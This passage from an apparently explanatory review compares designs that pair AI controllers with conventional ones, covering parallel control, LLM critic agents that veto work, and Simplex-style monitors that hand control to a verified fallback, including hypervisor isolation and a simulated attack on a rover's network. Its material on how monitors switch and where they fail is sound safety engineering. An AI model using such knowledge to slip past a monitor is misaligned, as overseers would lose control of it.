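u̇ = F·x + G·u + D − k·sgn(s)

F, G and D change from region to region. The quantity s is a weighted difference between how the real system has moved and how an ideal version of it would have moved, and sgn(s) is the sign of s, +1 or −1. The last term pushes the real system back towards the ideal one when the two diverge. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works if the errors of the linear models stay within known bounds. They also proved that the whole system settles at its target if certain matrix inequalities have a solution,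 and they ran two simulated examples. The proofs do not hold if the system leaves the regions that the models cover, which can happen when it starts near the edge. Only the real system is corrected, because the ideal version never changes.

*Discrete-Time Self-Learning Parallel Control* (2022), by Wei, Fei-Yue Wang and two colleagues, adds learning. Neural networks build an artificial system that covers a certain period of time, and an algorithm uses it to improve a sequence of control signals step by step. The method belongs to adaptive dynamic programming, a relative of actor-critic learning that also estimates a value function. The paper proves that its value function converges to within a bounded distance of the best possible one, and supports this with numerical results. The artificial system supplies predictions and the controller uses them, and the two do not swap roles.

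*Parallel learning* applies Wang's approach to machine learning. In *Parallel Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2017), including Wang, feed a small set of real data to an artificial system, which generates much more. For a vision program, the system could vary the camera angle, light and weather in a few street photographs. A learning program trains on the real and generated data together, and what it learns helps correct the artificial system and decide which real data to collect next. The program can also try out actions on a virtual copy of the situation, looking many steps ahead, and apply the best one to the real system.

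Li and colleagues also borrow *dual learning*, in which two agents do opposite tasks. For example, one translates a sentence from Chinese to English, and the other translates the result back. Any difference between the returned sentence and the original helps to train both agents. The agents test and train each other, but neither takes over the other's task. Li and colleagues present parallel learning as a framework and acknowledge that many of its details still need complete proofs.

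### Actors and critics that take turns

Sarkar proposed actual role swapping in 2018, for reasons unrelated to reliability. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes reasoning as a game in which all the players make claims and keep score of each other's claims, and Sarkar wanted reinforcement learning to work like that. The usual design has one network that is always the actor and another that is always the critic, but each unit in Sarkar's design has both a policy for acting and a value function for judging. The program draws two units at random from a population, makes one the actor and the other the critic for a fixed number of steps, and updates both from δ. Several pairs run at once.

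Sarkar published pseudocode but no experiments. All the units are AI, and Sarkar left populations with non-AI members to future work, so the proposal does not cover an AI system paired with a conventional one on the same task. The design also has the difficulty with V described above. A critic that meets a different actor in every interaction learns values for a mixture of actors, and these may fit none of them well.

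Recent systems keep the critic's role fixed. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for machining titanium rotor blades. One language-model agent routes each request, a second runs calculation tools, and a third looks up machining knowledge. A critic agent then accepts the result, sends it back for revision or escalates it to a person. The critic accepts a result only if it answers the question, takes every number from a tool's output, gives a source for every claimed constraint, and proposes adjustments that respect physical limits. If no result passes after a set number of rounds, the critic must escalate.

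To test the critic, the researchers ran 75 questions on each of six models, with and without it, and deleted some of the hints about which tools to use. They scored the choice of tools from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the system picked the tools it needed and few others. The average was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. In 61% of the trials with deleted hints, the run without the critic lacked a necessary tool and the run with the critic had them all. But the runs without the critic had no chance to try again, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critic's judgement. A version that retried without the critic would have separated the two effects.

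Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, report on a commercial financial analysis system made by their company, Isotopes AI. The agents that write code cannot approve it. Critics, which run on models from a different vendor than the agents that write code, can veto the work and force a retry. Of 522 sessions, 130 passed at the first attempt and 351 succeeded after the critics demanded changes, a success rate of 92.1%. Users rejected the other 41. In the 392 sessions that did not pass at the first attempt, retries used 38.6% of the computing credits and 21.8% of the processing time.

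"Success" here means the user did not reject the result, but users can miss errors. The company also counts every session that did not pass immediately as containing an error, although it could not measure how often critics rejected good work. In a separate comparison, a single agent solved an invoice-matching task in 6 of 10 trials, and the team solved it in 18 of 20. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in the team's favour about once in 13 comparisons.

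Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also multiply the share of errors that gets past each layer of critics, obtain 7.8%, and note that this matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. The two figures had to match because they measured the second layer's rate only on sessions that had escaped the first. Apart from rounding, the product is 41 out of 522 however much the critics' blind spots overlapped. They call independence an approximation.

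These critics correct individual outputs but do not train the agent that produced them, so it may repeat the same mistakes. They also do not work out a full answer of their own, so an actor and its critic in these systems are not a same-task pair.

### When the critic is wrong

An inaccurate critic can turn good behaviour into bad. Suppose the critic at the junction values a queue of 10 at −20 instead of −60, and everything else is as before. Giving 48 seconds now produces δ = −6 − 36 + 20 = −22, and giving 40 seconds produces δ = −10 − 18 + 20 = −8. Both values are negative, but the better action, 48 seconds, is discouraged more, so the actor drifts towards 40 seconds and the queue stays at 10.

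The critic recovers because r still reflects real queues. If the actor settles on 40 seconds, the critic's estimate sinks a little in every cycle, and 48 seconds scores better again after about 22 cycles (33 minutes). Recovery is slow because the critic updates its value for a queue of 10 partly from that same value. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this spread of errors into later estimates among the difficulties of learning with neural networks.

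A wrong reward is worse, because nothing corrects it. If the detectors can count only the first 10 cars in a queue, a queue of 30 earns the same reward as a queue of 10. The actor and critic will both learn that queues longer than 10 cars do no additional harm, and more training will reinforce the error.

Language models show a similar effect. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked a single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, and in three of them it switched to a wrong one. Five trials are very few, but they show why a critic's objection should not count as proof of an error.

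The main remedy is to check the critic's training data against an outside source, such as a person who occasionally counts the queue or a second detector further up the road. This takes labour or equipment, but a few checks a week would expose a detector that stops counting at 10. Another remedy is a frozen copy of the critic, known as a *target network*. The program uses this copy to compute V(s′) and refreshes it only occasionally, so that an error cannot compound from one update to the next. Learning becomes steadier but slower. In the example, the critic's value for a queue of 10 would move gradually from −20 towards −28 and then wait for the next refresh. Hoang and colleagues' limit on the number of rounds keeps the actor and critic from arguing indefinitely, but it leaves more work for the person who receives the unresolved cases.

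### When the two systems learn from each other

The comparator is useful because the two systems make different mistakes. Training each system on the other's answers removes some of those mistakes, but it also removes the differences that are the reason for having a pair.

The crossing shows how large the effect can be. The next table gives figures for similar cases after the engineers have used the 296 disagreements in 10,000 cases for training. Each trained system gives exactly the answers it has learned for the disputed cases, and its other answers do not change.

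| How the engineers use the disagreements | AI system wrong | Conventional system wrong | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 | 200 | 2 | 296 |
| The more confident system's answer, right 70% of the time, trains both | 91 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| One person's labels, right 95% of the time, train both | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| The same labels train only the AI system | 17 | 200 | 12 | 193 |
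| Two people label separately, and each system learns from one of them | 17 | 17 | 3 | 28 |

In the second row, both systems have become more accurate, and testing each one alone would suggest that the training succeeded. But if the light stops the cars whenever the systems disagree, the number of wrong answers that reach the street has risen from 2 to 91. The comparator finds no disagreements because the systems now give the same answers even when they are wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that an answer is correct.

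Outside labels reduce the damage but don't remove it. With one person's labels, both systems learn that person's mistakes, so 15 of the 17 remaining errors are the labeller's. Compared with no training, this eliminates 296 stops but adds 15 wrong answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 20 times as much harm as a stop, which is not true where pedestrians cross.

Two separate labellers do much better, because they rarely mislabel the same picture. The joint errors stay close to the original 2, while the stops fall by nine tenths. This takes twice the labelling. It also depends on the two people making mistakes independently, and both may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

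The fourth row amounts to freezing the conventional system. A frozen system keeps its own mistakes, so it remains a useful check on the AI system, but it also keeps causing stops and becomes outdated. If the council repaints the crossing, the stored picture no longer matches it, and the frozen system may output "occupied" for every picture.

Whichever method the engineers choose, they need some labelled cases that neither system trains on, because they can no longer judge the pair's performance by how often the two systems agree. They would need about 1,800 such cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 17 joint errors in the third row.

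Dual learning can fail in the same way. If the first translator turns the Chinese word for "red" into "green", and the second turns "green" back into the Chinese word for "red", the sentence returns unchanged and neither translator receives any correction. Only translations from another source would expose the mistake.

### When the roles swap at a bad moment

Switching from one controller to another can do harm even if each works well on its own. For example, a reactor might have a temperature error and a pressure error, measured on comparable scales. At each step, controller A removes both errors but creates a new pressure error twice as large as the temperature error was. Controller B also removes both, but creates a new temperature error twice as large as the pressure error was.

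Each controller is safe alone. Starting from a temperature error of 1 and no pressure error, A produces a pressure error of 2 and then removes it, so the reactor is on target after two steps. But if B takes over after the first step, it turns the pressure error of 2 into a temperature error of 4. If A then returns, it produces a pressure error of 8, which B turns into a temperature error of 16 at the next swap.

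A rule based on the record of success could cause this. After A's first step the error has grown from 1 to 2, so a rule that replaces the actor whenever the error grows would bring in B, then A again, and so on until something broke. Rapid swapping isn't always harmful. In the benchmark by Song and colleagues, picking a controller at random every 0.1 seconds was safer than picking one every second, so engineers have to know how their particular plant reacts to swapping.

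The simplest remedy is a minimum time between swaps. In the reactor, two steps are enough, because each controller then finishes what it started. Another remedy is to require a clear lead before a swap, such as several more correct answers where the two systems disagree, so that chance results do not flip the roles back and forth. Both remedies leave the weaker system in charge longer than necessary.

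Engineers can sometimes prove that no timing of the switches is dangerous by finding one Lyapunov function that falls at every step, whichever controller is acting. Zhang and colleagues do this to cover their controller's changes from region to region. Requiring such a proof rules out many useful pairs, however. The reactor's controllers can have no such function, because switching between them makes the errors grow without limit. A large neural network is also much harder to analyse in this way than a set of linear models.

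Parallel control can also smooth the handover between controllers. If one ordinary controller sets u = −2x and its replacement sets u = −5x, a swap at x = 1 makes the control signal jump from −2 to −5, which can damage a valve or a motor. Parallel control uses a law for u̇ instead, so the new controller starts from the present value of u and changes only how fast u moves. This removes the jump but slows the response, as seen earlier. A smooth swap can still make the system unstable, so the limits on swapping still apply.

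Those limits are dangerous if the acting controller fails just after a swap, because the minimum time between swaps would keep it in charge. Engineers can exempt emergency takeovers from the limit, as long as the return to normal roles remains slow.

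## What has been built on the framework and what was measured

Wang's group and its partners have applied the framework mainly to city traffic, but also to an ethylene plant, vehicle testing and an open-pit mine. The artificial systems handled simulation, planning, advice or training, while people and conventional equipment continued to run the actual systems. None of the projects paired AI with a conventional system on the same task, though an experiment with drivers in Qingdao came closest.

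The table shows what each artificial system did and the basis for each reported result. The published accounts mention no *control group*, meaning a comparable road, plant or set of people without the software.

| Application | What the artificial system did | Source of the result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses and taxis in Guangzhou, 2010 | Supported managers' decisions | Field operation | Earlier practice, in general terms |
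| Evacuation plans in Guangzhou | Simulated two plans | Simulation | Each other |
| Traffic signals in several places | Tested signal plans and supported control | Field operation | Earlier traffic, without figures |
| Route advice in Qingdao, 2020 | Modelled drivers and recommended routes | Before-and-after comparison | Same weekdays, one week apart |
| Visual puzzles | Modelled each person and chose the puzzles | Experiment with people | Earlier rounds |
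| Maoming ethylene plant | Trained new staff and scored workers | Field operation | The plant before the software |
| Vehicle tests in Changshu, 2016 | Supplied test scenes | Use in a competition | Nothing |
| Baorixile mine | Tried out ways of running the trucks | Field operation | Earlier operation, without figures |

### Public transport in Guangzhou

The group finished its first traffic management software in 2006 and had two newer versions by 2009. In *Parallel Control*, Wang writes that a fourth version successfully helped run Guangzhou's taxis and rapid buses during the Asian Games of November 2010.

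Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Traffic Management System and Its Application to the 2010 Asian Games*, describe software that supplied field data and supported managers' decisions about public transport. They claim that it helped make the service smooth, safe, efficient and reliable. They also claim, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2012) had in *Parallel Traffic Management System Helps 16th Asian Games*, that it moved the host city from rules based on experience and applied by hand to rules based on computation. Such a change in how managers make decisions doesn't show whether passengers waited less.

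Even a measured drop in waiting times would be hard to attribute to the software, because the city changed many other things that year. According to Development Asia, Guangzhou's bus rapid transit line opened only in February 2010. Human Transit (2010) reports that the city planned to bar half of all private cars from the roads each day during the Games, based on their number plates, and to make public transport free in return. Infobae's *Crowds Cause Chaos Before Asian Games* (2021), a later posting of a report from the time, describes huge crowds at bus stops and metro stations, where new security checks slowed people further. The city then gave up the free travel. Comparing November 2010 with November 2009 would measure the combined effect of all these changes. For the same reason, the crowds are not evidence that the software failed.

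The rush would have been a good test of the framework. Free fares and a ban on cars both push people towards buses, and an artificial city whose travellers choose between cars and buses is meant to show that kind of reaction. A forecast of the crowds, recorded before the fares changed, would have been strong evidence that the simulation was useful.

In *Parallel Public Transportation System and Its Application in Evaluating Evacuation Plans*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) ran two evacuation plans for the Games on an artificial transport system and took this as verification that the system is effective. Only a drill or a real evacuation could show whether the simulation ranked the plans correctly.

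In *A Parallel Transportation Management and Control System for Bus Rapid Transit*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2017) argue that scheduling a bus rapid transit line under changing conditions is too complicated for traditional methods, and they use the ACP approach instead. Their artificial system is a planning tool for the people who run the buses.

Work on urban rail has mostly remained at the proposal stage. Wang and several co-authors proposed a parallel system for city rail lines in 2010, but the 2024 review by Wang and colleagues names no rail line among its examples of transport systems in use.

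### Traffic signals

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing traffic signal control system based on parallel transportation management systems*, built an artificial version of Tailiu Road for a project to rebuild the road's signals. They used it to choose a control plan, estimate the plan's effect and forecast traffic, and they report that the method worked in practice. Kong, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Developing Parallel Control and Management for Urban Traffic Systems*, describe parallel software that works alongside a redesigned traffic system in Qingdao. Both projects introduced the parallel software together with other improvements, so the new signals alone might explain any shorter queues afterwards.

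Wang and colleagues write, without giving figures, that parallel software raised average speeds in Taicang, Jiangsu, and that in Qingdao it improved traffic and reduced spending on road building. The saving in Qingdao depends on an estimate of the roads the city would otherwise have built, which is harder to check than a speed.

*Parallel Transportation Management and Control System and Its Applications* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2016) extends the design to whole "smart cities", adds cloud computing and social media signals, and analyses one case study.

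### Drivers and their simulated counterparts

The most detailed measurements come from *parallel cognition*, a branch of the framework that pairs a person with a model of how that person makes decisions. In *Parallel cognition*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the two "peer systems" and keep both active throughout the task. The model learns from what the person does. Software then searches the model for good decisions and sends the person signals, such as a suggested route, that should lead to those decisions.

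Their first experiment covered central Qingdao, with 263 traffic zones, 50 main roads and 20 electronic road signs. From census data they generated 405,758 virtual travellers. The probability that a traveller takes a given route is proportional to

exp(c/L + d·F + f/G)

where L is the length of the route, F is how familiar the traveller is with it and G is how congested it is, the last two on a scale from 0 to 10. The coefficients c, d and f differ from traveller to traveller.

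Suppose c is 10 (with L in kilometres), d is 0.2 and f is 2. The usual route is 4 km long, with a familiarity of 9 and a congestion of 8. The alternative is 5 km long, with a familiarity of 3 and a congestion of 2. The exponents are 4.55 and 3.6, so the traveller takes the usual route 72% of the time, even though it is more congested. If the traveller knew both routes equally well, that share would fall to 44%. Advice that overcomes habit could therefore change which route the traveller takes.

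The researchers sent recommended routes to drivers through road signs, official websites and phone apps. They then compared queues on 11, 12 and 13 May 2020 with queues on the same weekdays a week later. Queues of eastbound traffic were 44.7%, 16.8% and 8.7% shorter with the advice. Queues to the north and south were 21% to 33% shorter, and queues to the west were slightly longer, which the researchers attributed to low traffic there.

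These are the best figures available for any field application of the framework, but they are weak evidence. They cover only three pairs of days, and the eastbound reduction varies fivefold among them. Ye and colleagues treat the two Mondays as having similar demand because they fall on the same weekday, but China was still lifting its first COVID-19 restrictions that month, so traffic could easily have changed within a week.

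Comparison with a neighbouring district without the advice would have shown how much of the change in queues the advice caused. If queues there had fallen by 15% between the same two weeks, the eastbound figures would imply that the advice shortened queues by 35% on one day and 2% on another, and lengthened them by 7% on the third. Ye and colleagues also cite the more than 85,000 drivers who received personal recommendations as a sign that the method works, but that number doesn't show how many drivers followed the advice.

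The arrangement comes close to a same-task pair because the virtual traveller and the real driver both choose a route for the same trip. It differs because, when they disagree, the model's learning method treats the driver's choice as correct. If a driver sits in the same queue every morning, the model learns to do the same. Any improvement has to come from the separate search for better routes, and agreement between the model and the driver is poor evidence that a route is good.

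The second experiment used puzzles from RAVEN, a set of 70,000 visual reasoning problems. Each puzzle shows eight pictures that follow hidden rules, and the player chooses which of eight candidates continues them. The software selected puzzles at random at first, then selected the kinds that each person was good at. Errors decreased for all seven picture features the researchers tracked, and accuracy approached 100% for the three that concern the overall layout.

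The choice of puzzles may explain this result entirely. Suppose a player gets 5% of one kind of puzzle wrong and 25% of another. With an even mix, the error rate is 15%. If the software raises the share of the easier kind to 90%, the error rate falls to 7%, though the player has learned nothing. Ye and colleagues wanted to reduce conflicts between people and machines by fitting the work to the person, and by that standard an easier mix is a success. But a control room operator cannot decline alarms that are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and they call both experiments "elementary".

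### The ethylene plant at Maoming

Ethylene, a raw material for plastics, comes from plants that run continuously for years between maintenance shutdowns. In *Parallel Control*, Wang reports that large Chinese plants stopped every three to four years, compared with every five to six in developed countries, and that each stop cost about 500 million yuan. Wang's group wanted to lengthen the time between stops by improving the management rules, and in 2005 it began building an artificial plant for Sinopec's Maoming site.

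The project produced two working systems and a prototype. New employees had to pass a course on the training system before they could start work. The evaluation system recorded what each worker did and calculated scores, bonuses and penalties. Workshop heads and team leaders had previously decided these by judgement, which often caused disputes. Wang reports that the system saved managers nearly an hour of meetings a day, and that staff said nobody could slack off any more.

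Wang also reports that the software added more than 100 million yuan to the plant's profits within a year. Fewer shutdowns could explain at most about half of that. Stopping every 3.5 years costs about 143 million yuan a year, and matching developed countries by stopping every 5.5 years would cut that to about 91 million, saving about 52 million. Some of the profit may have come from the site's expansion to a capacity of a million tonnes a year, which was also under way. Maoming was already an unusual plant, having once run for 79 months without a stop, the third-longest run in the world. The software was meant to lengthen the time between stops, but Wang gives no figure for that time after the software was introduced.

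The evaluation system took over a task that people had done before, so the plant could easily have paired people with the software on that task. For a few months, team leaders and the software could have scored the same shifts separately, and managers could have examined the cases where the scores differed. This would have revealed errors by both the team leaders and the software, such as the software penalising a worker for helping a colleague.

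### Vehicles

In *parallel driving*, a self-driving car has a software counterpart in a remote centre. The centre does some of the computing, guides the car and can take control of it, so the car needs fewer expensive sensors. *From Software-Defined Vehicles to Self-Driving Vehicles* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 2017 workshop where researchers discussed the idea, and describes a proving ground in Changshu with 350,000 square metres of test tracks. Organisers used parallel testing methods there in 2016, during a national competition for self-driving cars. In these tests, the artificial system supplies additional traffic scenes and human experts help judge the results. The paper gives no figures on whether parallel testing found faults that ordinary tests had missed.

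Their report includes a reduction in testing time by a factor of 300 to 100,000, but this figure comes from a separate project that University of Michigan researchers presented at the workshop. They modelled human drivers using 1.3 million miles of recorded driving, then made dangerous behaviour more common in simulation. For example, if a car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 lane changes, the simulation can make this happen once in 10 and count each occurrence as a thousandth of a dangerous cut-in. The method reduces the need for billions of failure-free hours, but its estimates are only as accurate as the model of human drivers.

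A talk from Tsinghua University at the same workshop described a system closer to a pair. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, software corrects the driver's steering, and its share of control depends on what the driver seems to intend. The researchers tested this in simulation. But the software adjusts the driver's steering and does not produce a separate answer to compare with it.

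### Mines and language models

In *parallel mining*, engineers use a virtual mine to test ways of running trucks before trying those methods in the real one. Wang and colleagues write that this has reduced human involvement and safety risks and raised efficiency at the Baorixile open-pit mine, but they give no figures. Driverless trucks would reduce the number of people exposed to danger with or without a virtual mine, so the review's claim doesn't separate the framework's effect from that of automation.

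*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) is a more recent paper from outside the framework, written at the mining company Eramet and the university Mines Paris. Guerin and colleagues say that nobody has proposed an integrated design in which AI agents coordinate a mine's control systems, digital twins, forecasts and operators under safety-critical constraints. Wang's group would presumably answer that parallel mining is such a design. Guerin and colleagues also say that no evaluation method covers response time, safety, the ability to audit decisions and the cost of each decision together. Without such a method, it is difficult to compare claims that a system has made a mine more efficient.

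Wang's group has also begun to add large AI models to its artificial systems. The 2024 review mentions a transport model called TengYun and a mining model called YUKON. It calls YUKON's release a milestone for the intelligence of the industry but reports no test of either model. Zhu and colleagues propose a data-gathering scheme in which language-model agents work with people and robots. They suggest mining, disaster prediction and health monitoring as potential uses, but offer only a design for a prototype.

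### Who produced the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Fenghua Zhu, of the state laboratory that Wang directed, is an author of all seven traffic papers from 2012 to 2017 discussed above, and Gang Xiong, of the same laboratory, is an author of six. Wang is an author of the papers on parallel cognition and parallel driving, and he alone wrote the account of Maoming. Researchers who built a system know it best, but they also choose which results to report. Because nearly the same people wrote the seven traffic papers, the papers can all share a mistake.

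The design of the studies matters more than the affiliations, though. Someone with a stake in the software can run a convincing trial by randomly choosing the days on which a city uses it and publishing the queue lengths for every day. A comparison of Guangzhou before and after the Games would reveal very little about the software's effect, even if an outsider made it.

In 2013 Wang wrote that the method was still at an early stage and that its effectiveness and practicality needed deeper testing. Two years later Xiong and colleagues wrote that pilots in transport, petrochemicals and the military had achieved good results, and that the approach was "possibly" a general solution. The 2024 review calls the theory mature but gives no measurements for the field results it adds.

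Results are also hard to generalise because "parallel" covers so many designs. The 2024 review applies the word to hospitals, blockchains, laser sensors, the treatment of gout, military command and philosophy. Some of this work includes ordinary, useful modelling. In agriculture, for instance, the group has spent two decades on GreenLab, a program that simulates how a plant forms its organs and divides its growth among them, using settings estimated from measurements of real plants. Even if GreenLab models plants very well, that is no evidence about traffic signals. The route advice in Qingdao and the staff scores at Maoming likewise share little beyond the use of a software counterpart, so success in one is weak evidence for the other.

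The framework's continued use in so many fields is some evidence that it helps researchers, but they also adopt frameworks because colleagues, journals and funders favour them. A common vocabulary can help a traffic engineer and a plant manager notice that they have the same problem, and testing rules on a simulation first is a good habit. Some of the applications, however, could not be shown to work. In a 2013 paper, Wang suggested building an artificial al-Qaeda, whose simulated Osama bin Laden would search the web and react to invented events. Nobody could repeat those events in reality to check whether the reactions were right.

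Applications by unconnected groups would be better evidence, but the clearest candidates are modest. In *Parallel Systems for Urban Passenger Transport Hub*, Liu and Li propose an artificial version of a station where passengers change between kinds of transport. They describe how to build it and which experiments to run on it, but they only expect it to improve management. The paper is also not fully independent, because Zhengxi Li co-wrote the bus rapid transit paper with Wang's colleagues.

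Chen, Peng and Li (2017), in *A Computational Experiment Approach to Public Traffic Demand Forecast*, come closer to an outside test. They surveyed travellers and built an artificial transport system in which each simulated passenger has beliefs, desires and intentions. They then used it to forecast where people would travel and by what means under several scenarios, with a school bus service as the case study. The study uses the artificial system and computational experiments of the ACP approach, but does not depend on running the artificial and real systems side by side. Others can check its forecast. A bus operator, for example, can count the children on each route a month later.

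## Equal partners or a trusted fallback in safety-critical systems

When an AI system controls a machine that can injure people, engineers usually give it and the conventional system unequal roles. The AI system does the work, and the conventional system, which is simpler and which engineers have checked far more thoroughly, takes over if the machine gets close to danger. This *trusted fallback* may be worse at the task than the AI system, but the AI system cannot overrule it. In a same-task pair, neither system has priority over the other.

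### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. According to Nesti and colleagues, Sha and others proposed it in 1994 to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them.

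Suppose an AI controller manages the water level in a tank 200 cm deep, and the inlet pipe can raise the level by at most 10 cm a minute. When a simple controller takes over, it shuts the inlet and then drains some water. The inlet valve takes three minutes to close, so the level could rise by up to 30 cm before the inflow stops. The simple controller can therefore prevent an overflow if it takes over when the level is at or below 170 cm, and these levels are called *recoverable*.

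The monitor has to switch earlier than that. If it reads the level once a minute and switches at 170 cm, a reading of 169 cm leaves the AI controller in charge. The AI controller may add 10 cm before the next reading, and the closing valve lets in 30 cm more, which brings the level to 209 cm. Switching at 160 cm leaves room for the extra minute. The monitor also needs a lower threshold for handing control back, perhaps 120 cm, because with a single threshold the controllers would keep swapping around 160 cm.

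The monitor never compares the two controllers' outputs. An absurd command at 80 cm does no immediate harm, and the monitor does nothing until the level gets too high. Engineers therefore need to know which levels are recoverable, but not which controller's output was better. Their safety argument also holds whatever the AI controller does, because the pipe sets the limit of 10 cm a minute.

Wheatman, Chen and colleagues explain the design's preconditions in *RADICS* (2021). No single decision may cause total failure, because the monitor would have no time to react. There must also be a safe alternative, but if none can be proven safe, a method that people already accept is enough.

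They tried the idea on simulated traffic lights at four junctions. The AI controller had trained on 500 cars an hour from each of eight entry roads, and the fallback was a fixed timer. The monitor switched to the timer when the average speed fell below 4 metres per second, and back to the AI when it rose above 5, after at least a minute. A second version also simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic every 10 seconds and switched early if the forecast was bad. This simulation was a small artificial system, used much as Wang would use one. For five minutes in the middle of the run, the researchers cut the traffic to 100 cars an hour on all but one of the roads. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

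| Controller | Usual traffic | Unusual traffic | Usual traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| AI alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with monitor and timer | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| The same, with forecasts | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The AI controller did badly when traffic was lighter than in its training. Both monitored versions beat the timer and the AI controller over the whole run, but they were slower than the timer during the disturbance because the monitor reacts only to trouble that has begun or that it can forecast. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary. It was a single run, and they picked the disturbance because the AI controller handled it poorly.

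### A pendulum and a rover

A monitor cannot protect the system if the AI can crash it, so Nesti and colleagues (2026) run both on one chip under a *hypervisor*, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and only it can access the motors and the safety-related sensors. The network can send only proposed commands to this second machine.

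Their first test used a rod that stands upright on the end of a motor-driven arm and falls unless the motor keeps correcting it. The AI controller is a small network, with 769 adjustable numbers, that learned to balance the rod in simulation. The fallback is a standard linear controller. The monitor combines the two angles and two speeds that describe the pendulum into a single index,

xᵀPx

where x lists the four quantities and the matrix P weights them. The index is 0 when the rod stands still and upright, and the fallback can recover from any state where it is below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. When the researchers gave the rod a strong push, the network drove it towards a fall, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed.

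The network has 4 milliseconds to respond. The slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. But a late answer isn't dangerous, because the monitor also checks that fresh outputs keep arriving.

Strictly, the monitor should act on a prediction of the next state, because one bad command could put the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. The researchers left out this prediction to save computing time, relied on a cautious estimate of the region of recoverable states, and never saw the problem occur. They also simulated starts from around the edge of that region, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and the fallback never failed. They acknowledge that sampling starting points cannot give an absolute guarantee.

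The second test used a rover that drives itself along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its network takes three distances from a laser scanner and outputs a speed and a rate of turn. The fallback cannot drive the corridor. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is near and at 1 metre per second when the obstacle is nearer. If the obstacle is closer still, the fallback stops the rover until a person approves a restart.

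The rover approached a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second and stopped short of it. When someone threw a cardboard box in its path, the software issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. The researchers then doubled the network's output to simulate an attack. The rover weaved more and hit the speed caps several times, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

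The switch worked in these runs, but there were too few to measure how often it would fail. The zones to the rover's sides are narrow because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The researchers justify the narrow zones by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, but the imitation attack doubled that speed. The network and the monitor rely on the same laser scanner, so a faulty scanner could mislead both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. Three of them have a stake in the company that makes the hypervisor.

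### How aviation divides the burden of proof

Aviation engineers used similar arrangements long before neural networks. In civil aviation, each function has a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it to avoid design mistakes. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a design can divide a level A function into parts with different levels.

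| Pattern | What happens in operation | Levels of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | One system does everything | A |
| Active system with monitor | The monitor disconnects the active system or marks its output invalid | Monitor A, active system C |
| Backup | The backup takes over when the primary system reports its own failure | Primary A, backup C; for an AI primary, the reverse |
| Monitor and backup combined | The monitor switches from the complex system to the backup | Monitor and backup A, complex system C |

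The first two ways of splitting the function deal with different faults. A monitor catches wrong outputs, but once it disconnects the active system, the aircraft loses the function. A backup restores the function, but only if the primary detects its own failure. A neural network that misreads an image usually produces an ordinary-looking output and reports no fault, so Fenn and colleagues consider combining the monitor and the backup, which is essentially Simplex. The aviation literature calls the general form of this pattern *runtime assurance*.

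Allowing level C for the AI system is a large concession, and Fenn and colleagues explain that current practice attaches three conditions to it. The AI system must really reach level C, the monitor must detect all of its failures in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Isolation like that on Nesti's rover can meet the last condition, but it is unclear whether anyone can meet the other two. Engineers have no agreed way to show that a neural network has reached a given level, and many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves neural networks.

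The monitor is harder to build for some tasks than for others. At the tank, any failure that matters raises the water level, which a float can measure. There is no such measurement for a network that recognises runways in camera pictures. Engineers could give the monitor a separate sensor for conditions in which the network does badly, such as poor light, but only if they know what those conditions are.

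The aviation industry's 1996 recommended practice also lists dissimilar, independent designs that carry out the same aircraft function. This is the closest of its patterns to a same-task pair, so aviation has some precedent for equal roles. But an AI member would need the kind of evidence that the other designs already have.

### The case for unequal roles

The main argument against treating the two systems as equal partners is that engineers can verify only the conventional one. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of how it works internally, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI system as little as possible and base the safety claim on conventional software that guards it.

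A guard that is probably free of faults also avoids the problem of joint failure. Suppose the AI system fails dangerously on 1 in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no fault that matters. The combination can then fail only if the guard has such a fault, which has a 1% chance, and even then it fails no more often than the AI system alone. The probability of failure on a given demand is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million. This calculation assumes only that the AI system's failure rate is the same whether or not the guard has a fault, not that the two fail independently. If two equal systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and engineers can't show that they fail independently, the safe claim for the pair is still 1 in 10,000.

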